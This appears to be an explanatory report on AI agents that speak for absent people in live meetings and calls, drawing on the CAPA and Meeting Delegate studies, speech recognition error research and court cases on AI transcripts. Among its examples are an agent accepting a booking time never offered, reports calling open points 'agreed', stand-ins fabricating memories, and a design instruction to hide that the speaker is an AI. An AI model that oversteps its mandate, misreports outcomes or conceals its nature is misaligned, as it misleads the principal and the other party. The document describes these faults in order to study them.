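# Keeping an absent principal informed when an AI acts for them in live conversations

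## Sending an AI into a live conversation

Live delegation means sending an AI agent into a meeting, call, interview or negotiation on behalf of a person or organisation that does not attend. The absent party is the principal and the agent is the delegate. The conversation is live because the other side answers at once, so nobody can check the delegate's words before they take effect. The principal learns afterwards what happened, usually by reading a summary.

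An employee or lawyer who attends a meeting for a principal comes back with notes and a memory of it, and the principal asks questions until they understand well enough what happened. An AI delegate can bring back more, because the system it runs on can store the whole conversation. This record may include audio, video, a transcript and a log of the delegate's actions, depending on what the product keeps. Few principals will go through the record. They read the report, typically a summary with decisions and action items, and use it to correct, reject or stand behind what the delegate did in their name. The central question of the subject is whether someone who was not there can know enough to do that.

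### A call about a supply contract

Suppose a shop owner gives a delegate a mandate, meaning instructions and limits, and sends them to a 45-minute call with a supplier about renewing a supply contract. During the call, the delegate accepts 30-day payment "if the owner confirms", and the supplier's colleague disputes the March delivery date. The report to the owner has one line on the outcome: "Agreed: 30-day terms, delivery in March."

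Both the 30 days and March came up on the call, but the word "agreed" is false for both. The payment terms still await the owner's answer, and someone on the supplier's side does not accept March. The delegate's acceptance is a commitment, meaning something it promised or accepted in the principal's name, but it is conditional. The colleague's remark is a contested moment, a point at which someone objects, refuses, attaches a condition or disputes a fact. An omission is something in the record that matters to the principal but is missing from the report, and the owner's report has two.

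At 150 words a minute, the call runs to about 6,750 words, so a 250-word report is 27 times shorter. Most of what the report omits should be omitted, such as greetings, repetition and the search for an old invoice. But if it also omits the four words "if the owner confirms", which are less than a tenth of one per cent of the call, a proposal that the owner can still turn down will look like a finished deal.

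### Notetaker, stand-in, negotiator

A notetaker records, transcribes and summarises a conversation, but it doesn't speak for anyone. If it were sent alone to the supply call, the supplier would have no one to talk to. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports that a recap of an hour-long video conference is ready in seconds.

A stand-in speaks for an absent person by answering questions and explaining their position. On the supply call, it could describe what the shop sells in spring while leaving the renewal decision to the owner. A negotiator can also commit the principal to an agreement, as the delegate in the example nearly did.

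A stand-in can become a negotiator by accident. Someone asks whether March suits the shop, the stand-in says it does, and the supplier books a lorry. The supplier took the answer as an acceptance, though the owner had meant the stand-in only to provide information. The role therefore affects how mistakes can be fixed. If a notetaker misreports what happened, a better account can correct the mistake. Stand-ins and negotiators also change what happens, and a better account can only show the principal how much needs to be undone.

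### What is in use in late 2026

Most products take notes for people who are present. The University of York's *New Zoom features* (2026) makes a typical pitch to staff and students, that the software writes the summary so people in the meeting can focus on the conversation. Full representation, in which an AI speaks for someone who is absent, is newer and much rarer.

Anthropic released Claude Meetings in beta in November 2026. Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*, reported that it works only in Google Meet so far. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) describes it, Claude joins a video call as a visible participant and posts a notice in the chat. It writes notes and action items, and it starts on documents or whiteboards while people are still talking. Participants can ask it questions aloud or in the chat, and by default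 it answers in writing. Claude therefore assists the people on the call rather than standing in for a missing colleague. The default settings would also keep it out of a call like the supply call, because Claude doesn't join when the invitation includes an outsider and leaves if one joins midway, unless an administrator allows it to remain.

Zoom has done more for people who miss the meeting. A user who cannot attend can send AI Companion 3.0 to take notes and extract action items, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom unveils AI Companion 3.0 amid other innovations to optimize employee time* (2025). In October 2026 the company announced personalised transcripts and summaries for invited users who were absent, Gillin (2026) reported in *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz*. In both cases the absent person receives information from the meeting but contributes nothing to it. Zoom's photorealistic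 avatars copy the face and movements of a user who is present but not "camera-ready", according to The Mainstream's *Zoom rolls out AI avatars and new productivity tools* (2026), so they do not stand in for an absent person.

True AI stand-ins exist mainly as executives' doubles and pilot projects. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) reported that some executives send AI replicas to investor calls and important video meetings. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes a bot that speaks to more than 1,000 employees for Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle. It also describes a marketing chief at the storage company Wasabi who presented at a board meeting through a video of an avatar. That presentation was not live, so someone could watch the video before the board did. Lou Shipley, who lectures at Harvard Business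 School, offered students meetings with his double and found that they wanted to meet him instead.

Job interviews may come next. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform from the head of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI that lets a recruiter question a job seeker's digital twin before meeting the person. TwinCafe's founder imagines recruiters sending agents of their own. Researchers have also built experimental stand-ins for ordinary team meetings. Among products that promise a complete stand-in, Otter's "Meeting Avatar" was still a prototype when Axios wrote about it in June 2025, and another tool had four followers on its Product Hunt launch page (*meetingstandin*, 2025). That tool offers to join calls, speak in the user's voice, ask pre-approved questions and send back a summary.

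AI agents already negotiate by telephone, but for small errands. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, calls businesses, books appointments and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who remain legally responsible for the calls. Google began letting Pixel 11 owners test calls made by its Gemini assistant, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Google announced a free rollout in six countries on 17 November, according to *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* by Rosenberg (2026), a Chicago consultant who sells AI receptionists. The principal can also be an organisation that receives calls. In July, Zoom opened its AI receptionist to all businesses, whichever phone provider they use, as Hale (2026) reported in *Zoom will let you add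 a fully AI receptionist at work*. A restaurant booking is a much smaller commitment than a supply contract, but the agent that makes it still accepts a time on someone's behalf.

### Why a conversation is harder to delegate than a document

If the shop owner had asked an AI to draft the renewal contract, the owner could read the draft, strike out the 30 days and send the rest. Email also leaves time for review. Read AI's *Digital Twin Changes the Culture of Work for 5MM Users* (2026) describes an assistant that people copy into email threads to arrange meetings and answer questions, and a tool of that kind could in principle hold each reply until its owner had read it. An AI on a live call can't hold every reply for review without breaking off the conversation.

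The principal can approve a plan before the conversation starts. CALL-E, a service from the Singapore company AI Rudder, makes phone calls for AI agents inside ChatGPT and other apps, and it dials only after the user has approved the exact plan for that call. The company's press release gives the reason that "a call can't be unsent" (*CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). This should work well for moving a dinner reservation, where the user can list nearly every acceptable answer beforehand. It helps less when the other side raises something the user didn't plan for, which is almost certain to happen in a 45-minute contract call.

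Even a good plan leaves the wording and timing to the delegate. AI Rudder's chief executive, Teng Ren, describes a restaurant host who begins "Tuesday at…" and then says she needs to check. The agent cuts in with "Great, Tuesday it is", accepting a time she never gave. Ren sells a solution to this problem, and his story is an illustration rather than data, but it shows that an agent can make a mistaken commitment in a few words.

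An AI can also answer written questions in a live meeting faster than the person it represents can check the answers. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes an internal agent that replies in the meeting chat for a presenter who is busy talking, and labels each message to show its source. In one 60-minute session it handled 158 questions, or one about every 23 seconds. Microsoft reports that around 90% of the agent's answers in early experiments were satisfactory. If that rate held in this session, about 16 answers were unsatisfactory, and they came too fast for the presenter to step in.

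Meanwhile, the other side acts on what it hears. A supplier who thinks the payment terms are settled moves to the next item, perhaps makes a concession there in return, and may reserve stock after the call. If the owner objects the next morning, then to the supplier, the owner seems to be going back on an agreement rather than declining a proposal, whatever the law says about the condition.

The owner also cannot repeat the conversation. A bad draft can be redone, but on a second call the supplier's team will remember the first and will have had time to agree on what to say. The colleague who objected to March might have given the reason if the delegate had asked on the spot. A day later, that colleague may have agreed with the rest of the team to say nothing.

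### From conversation to correction

What happened on the call reaches the owner, if at all, through a chain of stages.

| Stage | What it consists of | On the supply call |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What the people and the delegate say, and how they say it | A conditional yes to 30 days; an objection to March |
| Record | What the system stores | A transcript with both, if the speech recognition caught them |
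| Report | What the principal receives | "Agreed: 30-day terms, delivery in March." |
| Reader | What the principal takes from the report | The owner believes that both points are closed |
| Correction | What the principal does about it | Nothing, since nothing looks wrong |

For the condition on payment, let *a* be the chance that the record contains it, *b* the chance that the report then keeps it, *c* the chance that the owner notices it there, and *d* the chance that the owner then acts in time. The chance that all four happen is *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*. If each is 0.9, an invented but generous figure, the product is about 0.66, so about one condition in three fails at some stage. The overall chance also can't exceed the chance at the weakest stage. If reports kept only half of all conditions, owners would act in time on at most half, even with flawless transcription and very careful reading.

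If a report is bad, the principal can go back to the record, though how much that helps depends on what the product stored. Claude Meetings saves a transcript, a summary and descriptions of what was on screen, but no audio. This better protects the privacy of everyone present, but a principal who doubts a word in the transcript has no recording to check it against. The transcript also may not show whether an "mm-hmm" meant "yes" or "go on".

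Automation can also act on a report before the principal has read it. Zoom (2026) says its notetaker, My Notes, can send notes to a document or an email account and update a customer database as soon as a meeting ends. For routine meetings this saves tedious work. In the shop, the same automation could enter "delivery in March" into the stock system before the owner read it, and the owner would then have to correct the stock system as well as the supplier.

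### What an informed principal needs to know

The owner first needs to know what the two sides settled and what they left open. Reports focus on what was settled, but the open points matter as much to someone who has to decide what to do next. On the supply call, the two sides left open both of the points that the report lists as agreed.

The owner needs more precise information about commitments than about outcomes: what the delegate accepted, in what words, on what condition, and whether the mandate allowed it. If the mandate did not allow it, the owner may still approve the act afterwards, which is called ratification. Approving "30-day terms" without having seen the condition is poor approval, because the owner does not know that there was still a choice to make.

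Disagreements in a conversation show where an apparent agreement is weak. The colleague who disputed the March delivery date may have been wrong, and the supplier may deliver on time. But if the owner knows about the objection, they can ring to ask or hold off advertising the spring range. They would have no reason to do either if they had read only "delivery in March".

The last thing, openings that the delegate let pass, is the hardest to provide. Suppose the supplier mentioned that larger orders were getting better prices this year, and the delegate moved on to the next item. A summary of decisions would omit the remark because no one promised or objected to anything. Recognising it as an opening requires knowing what the owner wanted, including wishes left out of the mandate. The transcript would include the remark but would not flag that the delegate didn't ask about it.

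## What the delegate says and when it stays silent

After every turn (a stretch of talk by one speaker), the delegate decides whether to speak or stay silent. If a supplier mentions better prices for larger orders and the delegate says nothing, that is also a decision. Silence is usually right, since most turns call for an answer from somebody else or from nobody, but a wrong silence looks the same afterwards as a right one.

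### How a delegate decides

The simplest delegate is a language model with one long prompt. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built one in *MEETING DELEGATE*. Before the meeting, the principal lists the topics they care about and the information the delegate may share. During the meeting, the model reads the running transcript and decides whether to speak. A speech synthesiser reads out whatever it writes.

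The researchers cut off transcripts of 61 real project meetings at points where a participant was about to speak, which gave 846 test cases in which the delegate had to answer in that person's place. In 294 further cases, the conversation called on someone else and the delegate should have stayed silent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now old models, correctly chose whether to speak in roughly 70 to 80% of each kind of case. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed silent in about 90% of the cases where it should have, but it also failed to speak more often when it was its turn. About 60% of the replies contained at least one point that the real participant had made.

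Models sometimes stayed silent when they should have spoken. In some cases they recognised a direct question but did not answer it, and in others they reasoned that they couldn't interrupt because the conversation was still going. When Hu and colleagues replaced the principal's name in a direct question with a similar-sounding word, as speech recognition does when it turns "Jisen" into "Jason", GPT-4o's response rate fell from 94.3% to 68%. A principal reading the transcript of a missed question would see no reply, and the question would seem to be addressed to someone else.

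*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPA (Collaborative Agent Predictive Architecture), a system that splits the work among several modules, each of which calls a language model for one task. CAPA starts with a profile of the principal (role, expertise, way of speaking) and a briefing, a short list of points the principal would want to make. A module called the Perceiver then reads each new turn and updates a structured record of the meeting: the current topic, the decisions and open questions, the points already covered, each participant's position, and who has the floor.

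The Controller uses this picture to decide whether to speak, with input from three helpers. The first scores every point in the briefing from 1 to 10 for both relevance and novelty, multiplies the two scores, and multiplies the result by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that depends on how directly the point answers what someone has just asked. The second checks whether the point would repeat something. The third ranks the people present by how naturally each would speak next, and the Controller stays silent if somebody else is clearly ahead. If the Controller decides to speak, it commits to one point before a Generator puts it into the principal's style. This order is meant to stop the model from inventing claims as it writes.

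Suppose the supplier on the supply call asks whether 30 days would suit the shop, and the briefing contains "accept 30 days, subject to the owner's confirmation". Multiplying the point's relevance of 9 by its novelty of 7 and the full factor of 1.5 for a direct answer gives a score of 94.5. CAPA rates a point as highly suitable if it scores at least 50 and its relevance is at least 7, so the delegate speaks. For the remark about larger orders, the nearest point in the briefing might be "ask whether last year's prices still hold". A relevance of 4, a novelty of 8 and a factor of 0.5 give a score of 16, which counts as low, so the delegate stays silent. If the owner wrote nothing about prices, the briefing contains no relevant point for the delegate to score.

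CAPA also corrects itself during the meeting. Before each decision, a Predictor forecasts the next turn, but the Controller doesn't receive the forecast. After people speak, one judge module compares the forecast with what they said, and another grades the delegate's choice. A Recalibrator uses both verdicts to correct the picture of the meeting.

### The test on 137 meetings

Khan and colleagues tested CAPA on the AMI corpus, a public collection of recorded meetings. In each of the 137 meetings they used, four people play a project manager, an industrial designer, an interface specialist and a marketing expert designing a remote control. The researchers treated one participant at a time as absent. They built that person's profile from the first 60% of the meeting and tested CAPA on the rest.

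The test counts idea units, each of which is one decision-relevant claim, proposal or fact that the "absent" person really introduced, usually in one or two utterances. Each unit has its own five-turn episode, which begins at a cue, the last turn the delegate may read before it has to act. The delegate gets credit if, within those turns, it makes the same point as the real person without inventing anything or repeating what the group has already dealt with. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the prompt-only delegate of Hu and colleagues with the same model and briefing.

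| Outcome, averaged over meetings | Prompt-only delegate | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the absent person's point in time (credited recovery) | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke, but earned no credit (uncredited attempt) | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Silent throughout | 51.4% | 2.5% |

Hallucination, here meaning content without support in the conversation or the briefing, was 0.6% for CAPA and 1.5% for the prompt-only delegate.

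The gain came from speaking more often. The prompt-only delegate spoke in 48.6% of episodes and CAPA in 97.5%, and each earned credit in about 54% of the episodes where it spoke. A principal who sends CAPA therefore misses far fewer openings but has about twice as many uncredited remarks to answer for. Because every episode contains an opening, these rates don't measure how well CAPA holds back when the principal had nothing to add.

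An uncredited attempt isn't always a mistake. The delegate gets no credit for raising a different point from the briefing, even if the principal would have been glad to hear it. Other attempts came too late or drifted off the topic. The worst kind for a principal is the right point without its qualifier, such as saying "30 days is fine" on the supply call instead of "30 days is fine if the owner confirms". The low hallucination rate is little reassurance here, because the 30 days are in the briefing and a checker could easily pass the sentence as supported.

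Khan and colleagues credit the improvement to the structured picture of the meeting. On 20 of the meetings, they replaced this picture with 50 turns of raw transcript and also removed the self-correction. Credited recovery fell from 50.5% to 28.1%, which supports their explanation. But silence rose only from 2.1% to 10.9%, still far below the prompt-only delegate's 51.4%, so most of the drop in silence probably comes from the rest of the design, in which a separate module has to accept or reject specific points.

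These numbers may not hold for a supply call. The AMI meetings are staged, and nobody in them stood to lose money. The main runs used a version of GPT-4o that was almost two years old when the study appeared. Language models did the grading, and they agreed substantially but not perfectly with human annotators. The test also replayed recordings, so nobody could react to what the delegate said. CAPA took about 11 seconds on average to respond, even without the pauses that the test software added, and a real supplier wouldn't have waited that long. At 150 words a minute, the others would have said about 28 words in that time.

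In ten real research meetings, which provided only 47 episodes, CAPA stayed silent in 1.2% of episodes and recovered 73.6% of the ideas. On 20 AMI meetings, it recovered 70.9% of the ideas with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 53.7% with GPT-4o. But hallucination rose from zero to 5.6%, and off-topic remarks rose from 5.2% to 18%. A more capable model may therefore miss fewer chances to speak but make more unwanted remarks on the principal's behalf.

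### A log of silences

A complete transcript records anything CAPA says wrong, but it doesn't show where CAPA should have spoken and didn't. In one AMI meeting, the marketing expert asks the group, "Are LEDs beneath the buttons?" The interface specialist's briefing included a point about placing the lights around or within the buttons. CAPA made that point, as did the real specialist one turn later, but the prompt-only delegate stayed silent. In a live meeting, its principal would have read the question and whatever came next, with no sign that the delegate should have spoken.

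If the delegate stays silent when it could have spoken, the principal may notice the missed chance in the transcript but can't tell whether the delegate overlooked it, judged it irrelevant or thought someone else should answer. The system has to log the delegate's decisions, including decisions to do nothing, so that the principal can find out.

Such a log needn't require much new machinery. Khan and colleagues write that the prompt-only delegate's silences leave no decision trace, yet in the LED example it did give a reason, that there was "no explicit or implicit cue" for the specialist. CAPA's modules already produce far more detail at every decision. For the remark about larger orders, an entry built from the same kinds of fields could look like this:

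| Field | Entry at 31:10 on the supply call |
|---|---|
| Last turn | Supplier: "Bigger orders are getting better prices this year." |
| Topic | Delivery, with prices mentioned in passing |
| Floor | Open; nobody addressed the delegate |
| Open questions | The March delivery date, which the supplier's colleague disputes |
| Points considered | "Ask whether last year's prices still hold": score 16, low |
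| Decision | Stay silent |
| Reason | No point in the mandate fits the remark well enough |
| What followed | The supplier turned to an old invoice; nobody came back to prices |

An owner who sees this entry can call the supplier about volume prices the same day and add the subject to the next mandate.

The details matter more than any label the system gives them. CAPA's feedback module is instructed to call a silence a "missed opportunity" only when it follows an explicit cue, such as a direct question. The supplier was speaking to nobody in particular, so CAPA would classify this silence as appropriate. That is correct under the delegate's own rules, but only the owner knows that the shop was thinking of doubling its order.

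If a turn averages 15 words, a 45-minute call has about 450 turns and could produce as many log entries, nearly all for silences that were correct, so nobody would read the whole log. A useful filter might show the owner only the silences after someone mentioned money, dates or terms, and those where a point in the briefing scored well but the delegate held it back. The log still depends on the Perceiver. If the Perceiver missed the remark about prices, the entry would list only delivery as the topic, and the filter would have to search the transcript itself to find the remark.

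Hu and colleagues want users to have audit logs of a delegate's actions and decisions. They would also introduce delegates in phases. Early delegates would share only approved information and make no decisions. Later ones could propose decisions and ask for approval, and only the last would decide on their own.

### How people hear a stand-in

When the delegate speaks, people tend to believe it, which is a problem for the principal. In *Dittos*, Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that look and sound like a particular absent colleague and know some of what that colleague knows. After focus groups with 24 people, they had 10 teams (39 people) hold meetings with a Ditto and with an agent that didn't resemble the absent person. Researchers operated both agents behind the scenes. The Dittos in particular showed promise in creating a sense of presence and trust and in informing the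 teams' decisions. Participants also worried about professional reputation and about who is responsible for what the agent says.

*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025) also covers the absent person. It presents SEAM, a system for meetings in virtual reality. Thirty people met in pairs to plan a weekend with a fictional friend, Lee, who had sent a stand-in. The stand-in nodded, turned towards whoever was speaking, and had prepared answers about the place, the activity and the food. It replied to anything else by saying that Lee would answer later. A researcher listened in and triggered each answer by hand, so the results concern people's reactions and not an AI's competence.

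Fourteen of the 15 pairs took Lee's preferences into account, but they had been instructed to, so this is weaker evidence than what participants said afterwards. One gave up pizza for beef noodles after the stand-in pointed at a model of the noodles, and Bai and colleagues found that the pairs treated the stand-in's answers as genuine input from Lee. At least one participant was more careful and wanted to check with Lee after the meeting.

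Another 15 people then watched the recordings from the stand-in's position, imagining that they had missed the meeting. They could pause and record comments, and 73% did, but by then the pairs had moved on from the stand-in's answers. One viewer objected, "I'm not good at swimming", then watched the group choose the beach. The researchers had written the stand-in's answers, so some mismatch with the viewers' wishes was inevitable. The shop owner's correction would also come too late. Whether the delegate's answer also binds the owner is a separate legal question.

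The resemblance itself may add to the trust. Cutrell, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Dittos*, a position paper from the Microsoft Research team behind the earlier study, write that people may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant even when the same AI produces the words of both. Over three years of building and testing, the team saw Dittos fabricate memories and confidently state things the person would never say. They don't report how many times this happened. A colleague who hears an invented memory in a familiar voice has little reason to doubt it. CAPA's design would make doubt even harder, because the Generator's instructions forbid any wording that reveals an AI. Khan and colleagues do say live use would require the consent of everyone present.

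Several SEAM participants wanted a more modest stand-in that says "I will reply later" when it isn't sure, and one wanted to hear about any really important decision before the stand-in made it. CAPA's list of actions doesn't include such a reply. It can stay silent, answer a cue or chime in. On the supply call, "the owner will get back to you on that" would have kept both the payment terms and the volume prices open. Unlike silence, it would also have left a line in the transcript for the owner to find, though it might have annoyed the supplier, and the owner would have had to make another call.

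## From speech to transcript

A delegate's own words are easy to record because the system can store the text it wrote, though that text won't show where somebody cut the delegate off. Everyone else's words reach the system only as sound, which automatic speech recognition has to turn into text. The software detects where someone is speaking, recognises the words, separates the speakers and names them. Products may combine these steps or change their order, but in all of them an early mistake can pass through the later stages. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of software that drafts doctors' notes from consultations, explains that this happens because each stage works from the output of the one before and has no direct access to the conversation.

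### Detecting speech

Speech recognisers built for meetings often split the audio into short frames and label each frame before identifying words. *Efficient Conversational Multi-Talker ASR with Predicted Speaker-Agnostic Activity Streams* (He, Rybicka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four labels: silence, the target speaker alone, another speaker alone, and overlapping speech. The recogniser then processes each frame according to its label.

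The detector can mistake quiet speech for silence. Suppose the supplier's colleague turns away from the microphone and mutters "March is too early". If the detector misses this, the transcript may go straight from the supplier's offer to the next item. The owner sees no gap and believes that nobody objected.

Recognisers can also make the opposite mistake and produce words that nobody said. In the blog post *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* (2026), Saunders recounts a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that recognisers sometimes generated text during long silences, and that invented text was more common in recordings with more non-speech. The transcript of a call could therefore show someone agreeing when they had only paused.

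Later systems handle non-speech better. Explicit silence labels, like those of He and colleagues, should make the recogniser less likely to invent words. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played simulated consultations with added noise to six commercial scribes. All six excluded the sounds of typing and shuffling paper from their output, but all six also left out relevant words or details. An owner should still be suspicious of a stray sentence beside a long pause, but should also consider what the record may have left out.

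### Recognising words

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which compares it with a correct transcript made by a person:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words people spoke. Suppose the supplier says the ten words "You will not have to pay a deposit for this", and the delegate answers, "Agreed."

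| What the transcript has | Errors | Word error rate | What the owner believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will have to pay a deposit for this" | "not" left out | 10% | The shop owes a deposit |
| "You will not have to pay deposit for this" | "a" left out | 10% | No deposit |
| "You will not have to pay the deposit for uh this one" | One word replaced, two added | 30% | No deposit |

In the first version, the recogniser transcribed the delegate's "Agreed" correctly, but that word now commits the shop to a deposit. The third version has three times the error rate and does no harm. If the lost "not" were the only mistake in the 6,750-word call, the transcript would look nearly perfect, with an error rate of 0.015%.

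*AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes a Michigan criminal case in which an AI transcript of a police interview had the suspect saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." That reads like a request for a lawyer, and a clear request would have required the police to stop. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the audio and found that the first word was wrong. The man had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

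Other errors are too strange to mislead anyone for long. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) report that at an Amsterdam hospital the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as "patient reports no fun". Their system can use the patient's chart, for instance to match a spoken "diuretic" to the exact drug and dose. A delegate with access to the shop's past orders could correct product names in the same way, but past orders wouldn't show whether the supplier said "not".

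Speech recognisers' error rates depend heavily on the microphone. The research competition NOTSOFAR-1 tests systems on 315 recordings of real meetings, in which people often talk over each other. Saunders reports that the winning system got about 22% of words wrong using audio from a single device in the room and about 11% using several microphones.

At 22%, the transcript of the supply call would contain about 1,500 errors, and at 11% about 740. A call may be transcribed more accurately than a meeting in a room, since people on a call often speak into their own computers. Headsets would probably help further, though they still pick up some of what people nearby say. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), which uses the same meetings and two sets of recordings made in homes, notes that this makes close microphones harder to compare with distant ones. If the supplier and the colleague share one speakerphone,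 the call is much closer to the competition's single-device recordings.

An average error rate also doesn't show whose words go missing. Kuhn cites recent work on home health visits, where speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients. He suspects similar problems with limited English, atypical speech and accents that are rare in training data, although research on scribes hasn't yet measured all of these. On the supply call, if the colleague who disputes March has such an accent and the supplier doesn't, the transcript is more likely to lose the objection than the offer. The owner would then see more agreement than there was, even if the overall error rate was low.

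### Separating and naming speakers

Software separates speakers by grouping stretches of speech that seem to come from the same voice, a step called diarisation. This is difficult when people talk over each other. Suppose the supplier says "March is fine" while the colleague says "not for the whole order". If the software merges the two voices and drops the "not", the transcript reads "March is fine for the whole order". The owner would then believe that the supplier had promised the whole order for March, which the colleague was denying.

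Separating speakers well also takes computing time. In many systems the recogniser goes through the recording once for each speaker, so a meeting of eight people takes eight passes. A method by He and colleagues assumes that no more than two people talk at once, so it merges all the speakers into two streams and needs only two passes. On two collections of recorded meetings this was 44% and 87% faster, and the word error rate rose by less than 2% of its previous value. A version that also skips diarisation was 79% and 132% faster, but the error rate rose by 10% and 21% of its previous value, so a rate of 20% would become 22% in the first collection and about 24% in the second. A vendor might accept the extra errors to save money, and the owner wouldn't know.

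The two streams also don't identify who is talking, so He and colleagues have to match the words to people afterwards. Matching by time alone fails when two people speak during the same few seconds, because either could have said any of the words. Keeping overlapping speakers in different streams reduces that confusion.

A transcript for an absent principal needs to name the speakers as well as separate their voices. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that a misattributed word can attach a commitment to the wrong person, whereas a missing word makes the record less complete. They tested commercial and academic systems on 129 office meetings from NOTSOFAR-1, using the sound from one device in each room. Their main measure counts a word as wrong if the transcript gives it to the wrong person, and it requires each person to keep one identity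 across all the meetings. ThyVoice did best, with an average of 47 errors per 100 words, but it is made by Foyer, where all three authors work or worked. The next system had 55. These averages include noisy versions of the office meetings and recordings of dinner parties, which are especially hard. Naming speakers is easier on video calls where participants join from separate accounts, because the software can take names from the accounts. Two people sharing one laptop would still appear under one name.

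Attributing words to the wrong speaker can change the meaning of a clinical note. Kuhn explains that a clinical scribe can transcribe a doctor's question correctly but attribute it to the patient, so the note records a symptom the patient never reported. The same kind of error can turn family history into the patient's own history. Kuhn gives no rate for these errors, but Ha and colleagues observed them when testing six scribes. With three or more speakers, two of the scribes often failed to tell people apart, and the notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient. Another scribe included information from an interruption in the note. The test used only four simulated consultations, and the products may have improved since.

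On the supply call, the delegate might ask, "So delivery in March?" If the transcript attributes that line to the supplier and omits the question mark, the word error rate is still zero. The owner would read that the supplier confirmed March, when the supplier may not have answered.

### What sound leaves out

Even a perfect transcript contains only what people said aloud. Kuhn's list of the information that scribes lose includes gestures and things a doctor notices but doesn't mention. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a camera can recover. Ten pharmacists acted out interviews about a patient's medicines and filmed them with smart glasses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a medication history from each of 100 recordings, once using video with sound and once using sound alone.

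| Field | Correct with video | Correct with audio only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 96% | 91% |
| Name of the medicine | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes | 98% | 99% |
| All fields | 98% | 81% |

Omissions fell from 358 with audio to 10 with video. Errors in a medicine's strength and form accounted for 267 of the 410 audio errors, probably because people seldom read out a label they can both see. Video made no significant difference to errors in the reason for taking a medicine or in the clinical notes.

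The conditions favoured video because the medicine packs were present in every interview, the lighting was mostly good, and the researchers had refined the model's instructions on video recordings only. The model also made mistakes with video, such as recording a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Wrong entries, as opposed to missing ones, fell only from 52 to 36, which could be chance. But the scribe also supplied selected images and a full transcript, from which a reader could recover all ten of the missing items.

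A shared screen is the nearest equivalent on the supply call. If the supplier puts up a price list and says "you'd be in this column", an audio transcript won't include the price. The owner might assume last year's price still holds. The descriptions of on-screen content that Claude Meetings saves could supply the price if they include the right column.

Tone and gesture are harder to convey in a transcript. The gains in the pharmacists' study came mainly from printed labels, so they are weak evidence about faces and voices. "March, sure" looks the same in a transcript whether the supplier says it cheerfully or after a sigh, and the owner may mistake a reluctant answer for a firm one. A system could add "sounded reluctant", but that would be an interpretation, and the owner would need the recording to judge it.

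### The Camarillo transcript

In April 2026, a federal court in California refused to consider an automatic transcript because nobody had shown it to be accurate. Camarillo Hospitality, a motel franchisee, was in a dispute with its franchisor, G6 Hospitality, over booking money G6 had withheld. The court told both sides to meet and narrow their disagreements over G6's compliance with an earlier order. They met on Microsoft Teams, and the transcription service Otter.ai automatically produced transcripts.

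Camarillo filed them and argued that they contained admissions by G6, according to *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, an account of the order by the law firm Lathrop GPM. G6's lawyer replied that the recording was made without his consent, in violation of California law. The court concluded that neither side really understood how Otter worked or whether its record was accurate. Saunders quotes Judge Jennifer Thurston, who wrote that "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". Saunders adds that logging in to the meeting had started the recording and that nobody there knew it was running.

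The judge didn't find that the transcripts were wrong, and Camarillo won its main point without them. Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026) explains that both sides accepted that G6 had failed to release $406,958 on time. The court ordered G6 to pay within 48 hours or explain why it should not be held in contempt.

In 2024, a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatic transcripts because they contained errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026). In *Use of an A.I. Recorder in Depositions?*, the lawyer Michael Berman asks who will have to show that an AI tool is reliable, and whether anyone has tested it or knows its error rate. He discusses an August 2026 ruling in which a court in Nevada found no procedural defect in a request to use an AI recorder but left the substantive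 questions open.

An absent principal is in a weaker position than either side in Camarillo. The lawyers there had been at the meeting and could have compared the transcripts with what they remembered. Only the supplier's people remember the supply call, so the owner's best check on a disputed sentence is the audio, which also settled the wording in the Michigan case. But Claude Meetings keeps no audio, and the Amsterdam hospital's system deletes its recordings after a week. Either policy could leave the owner without audio if a dispute about a March delivery doesn't start until March.

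## What summaries keep and what they leave out

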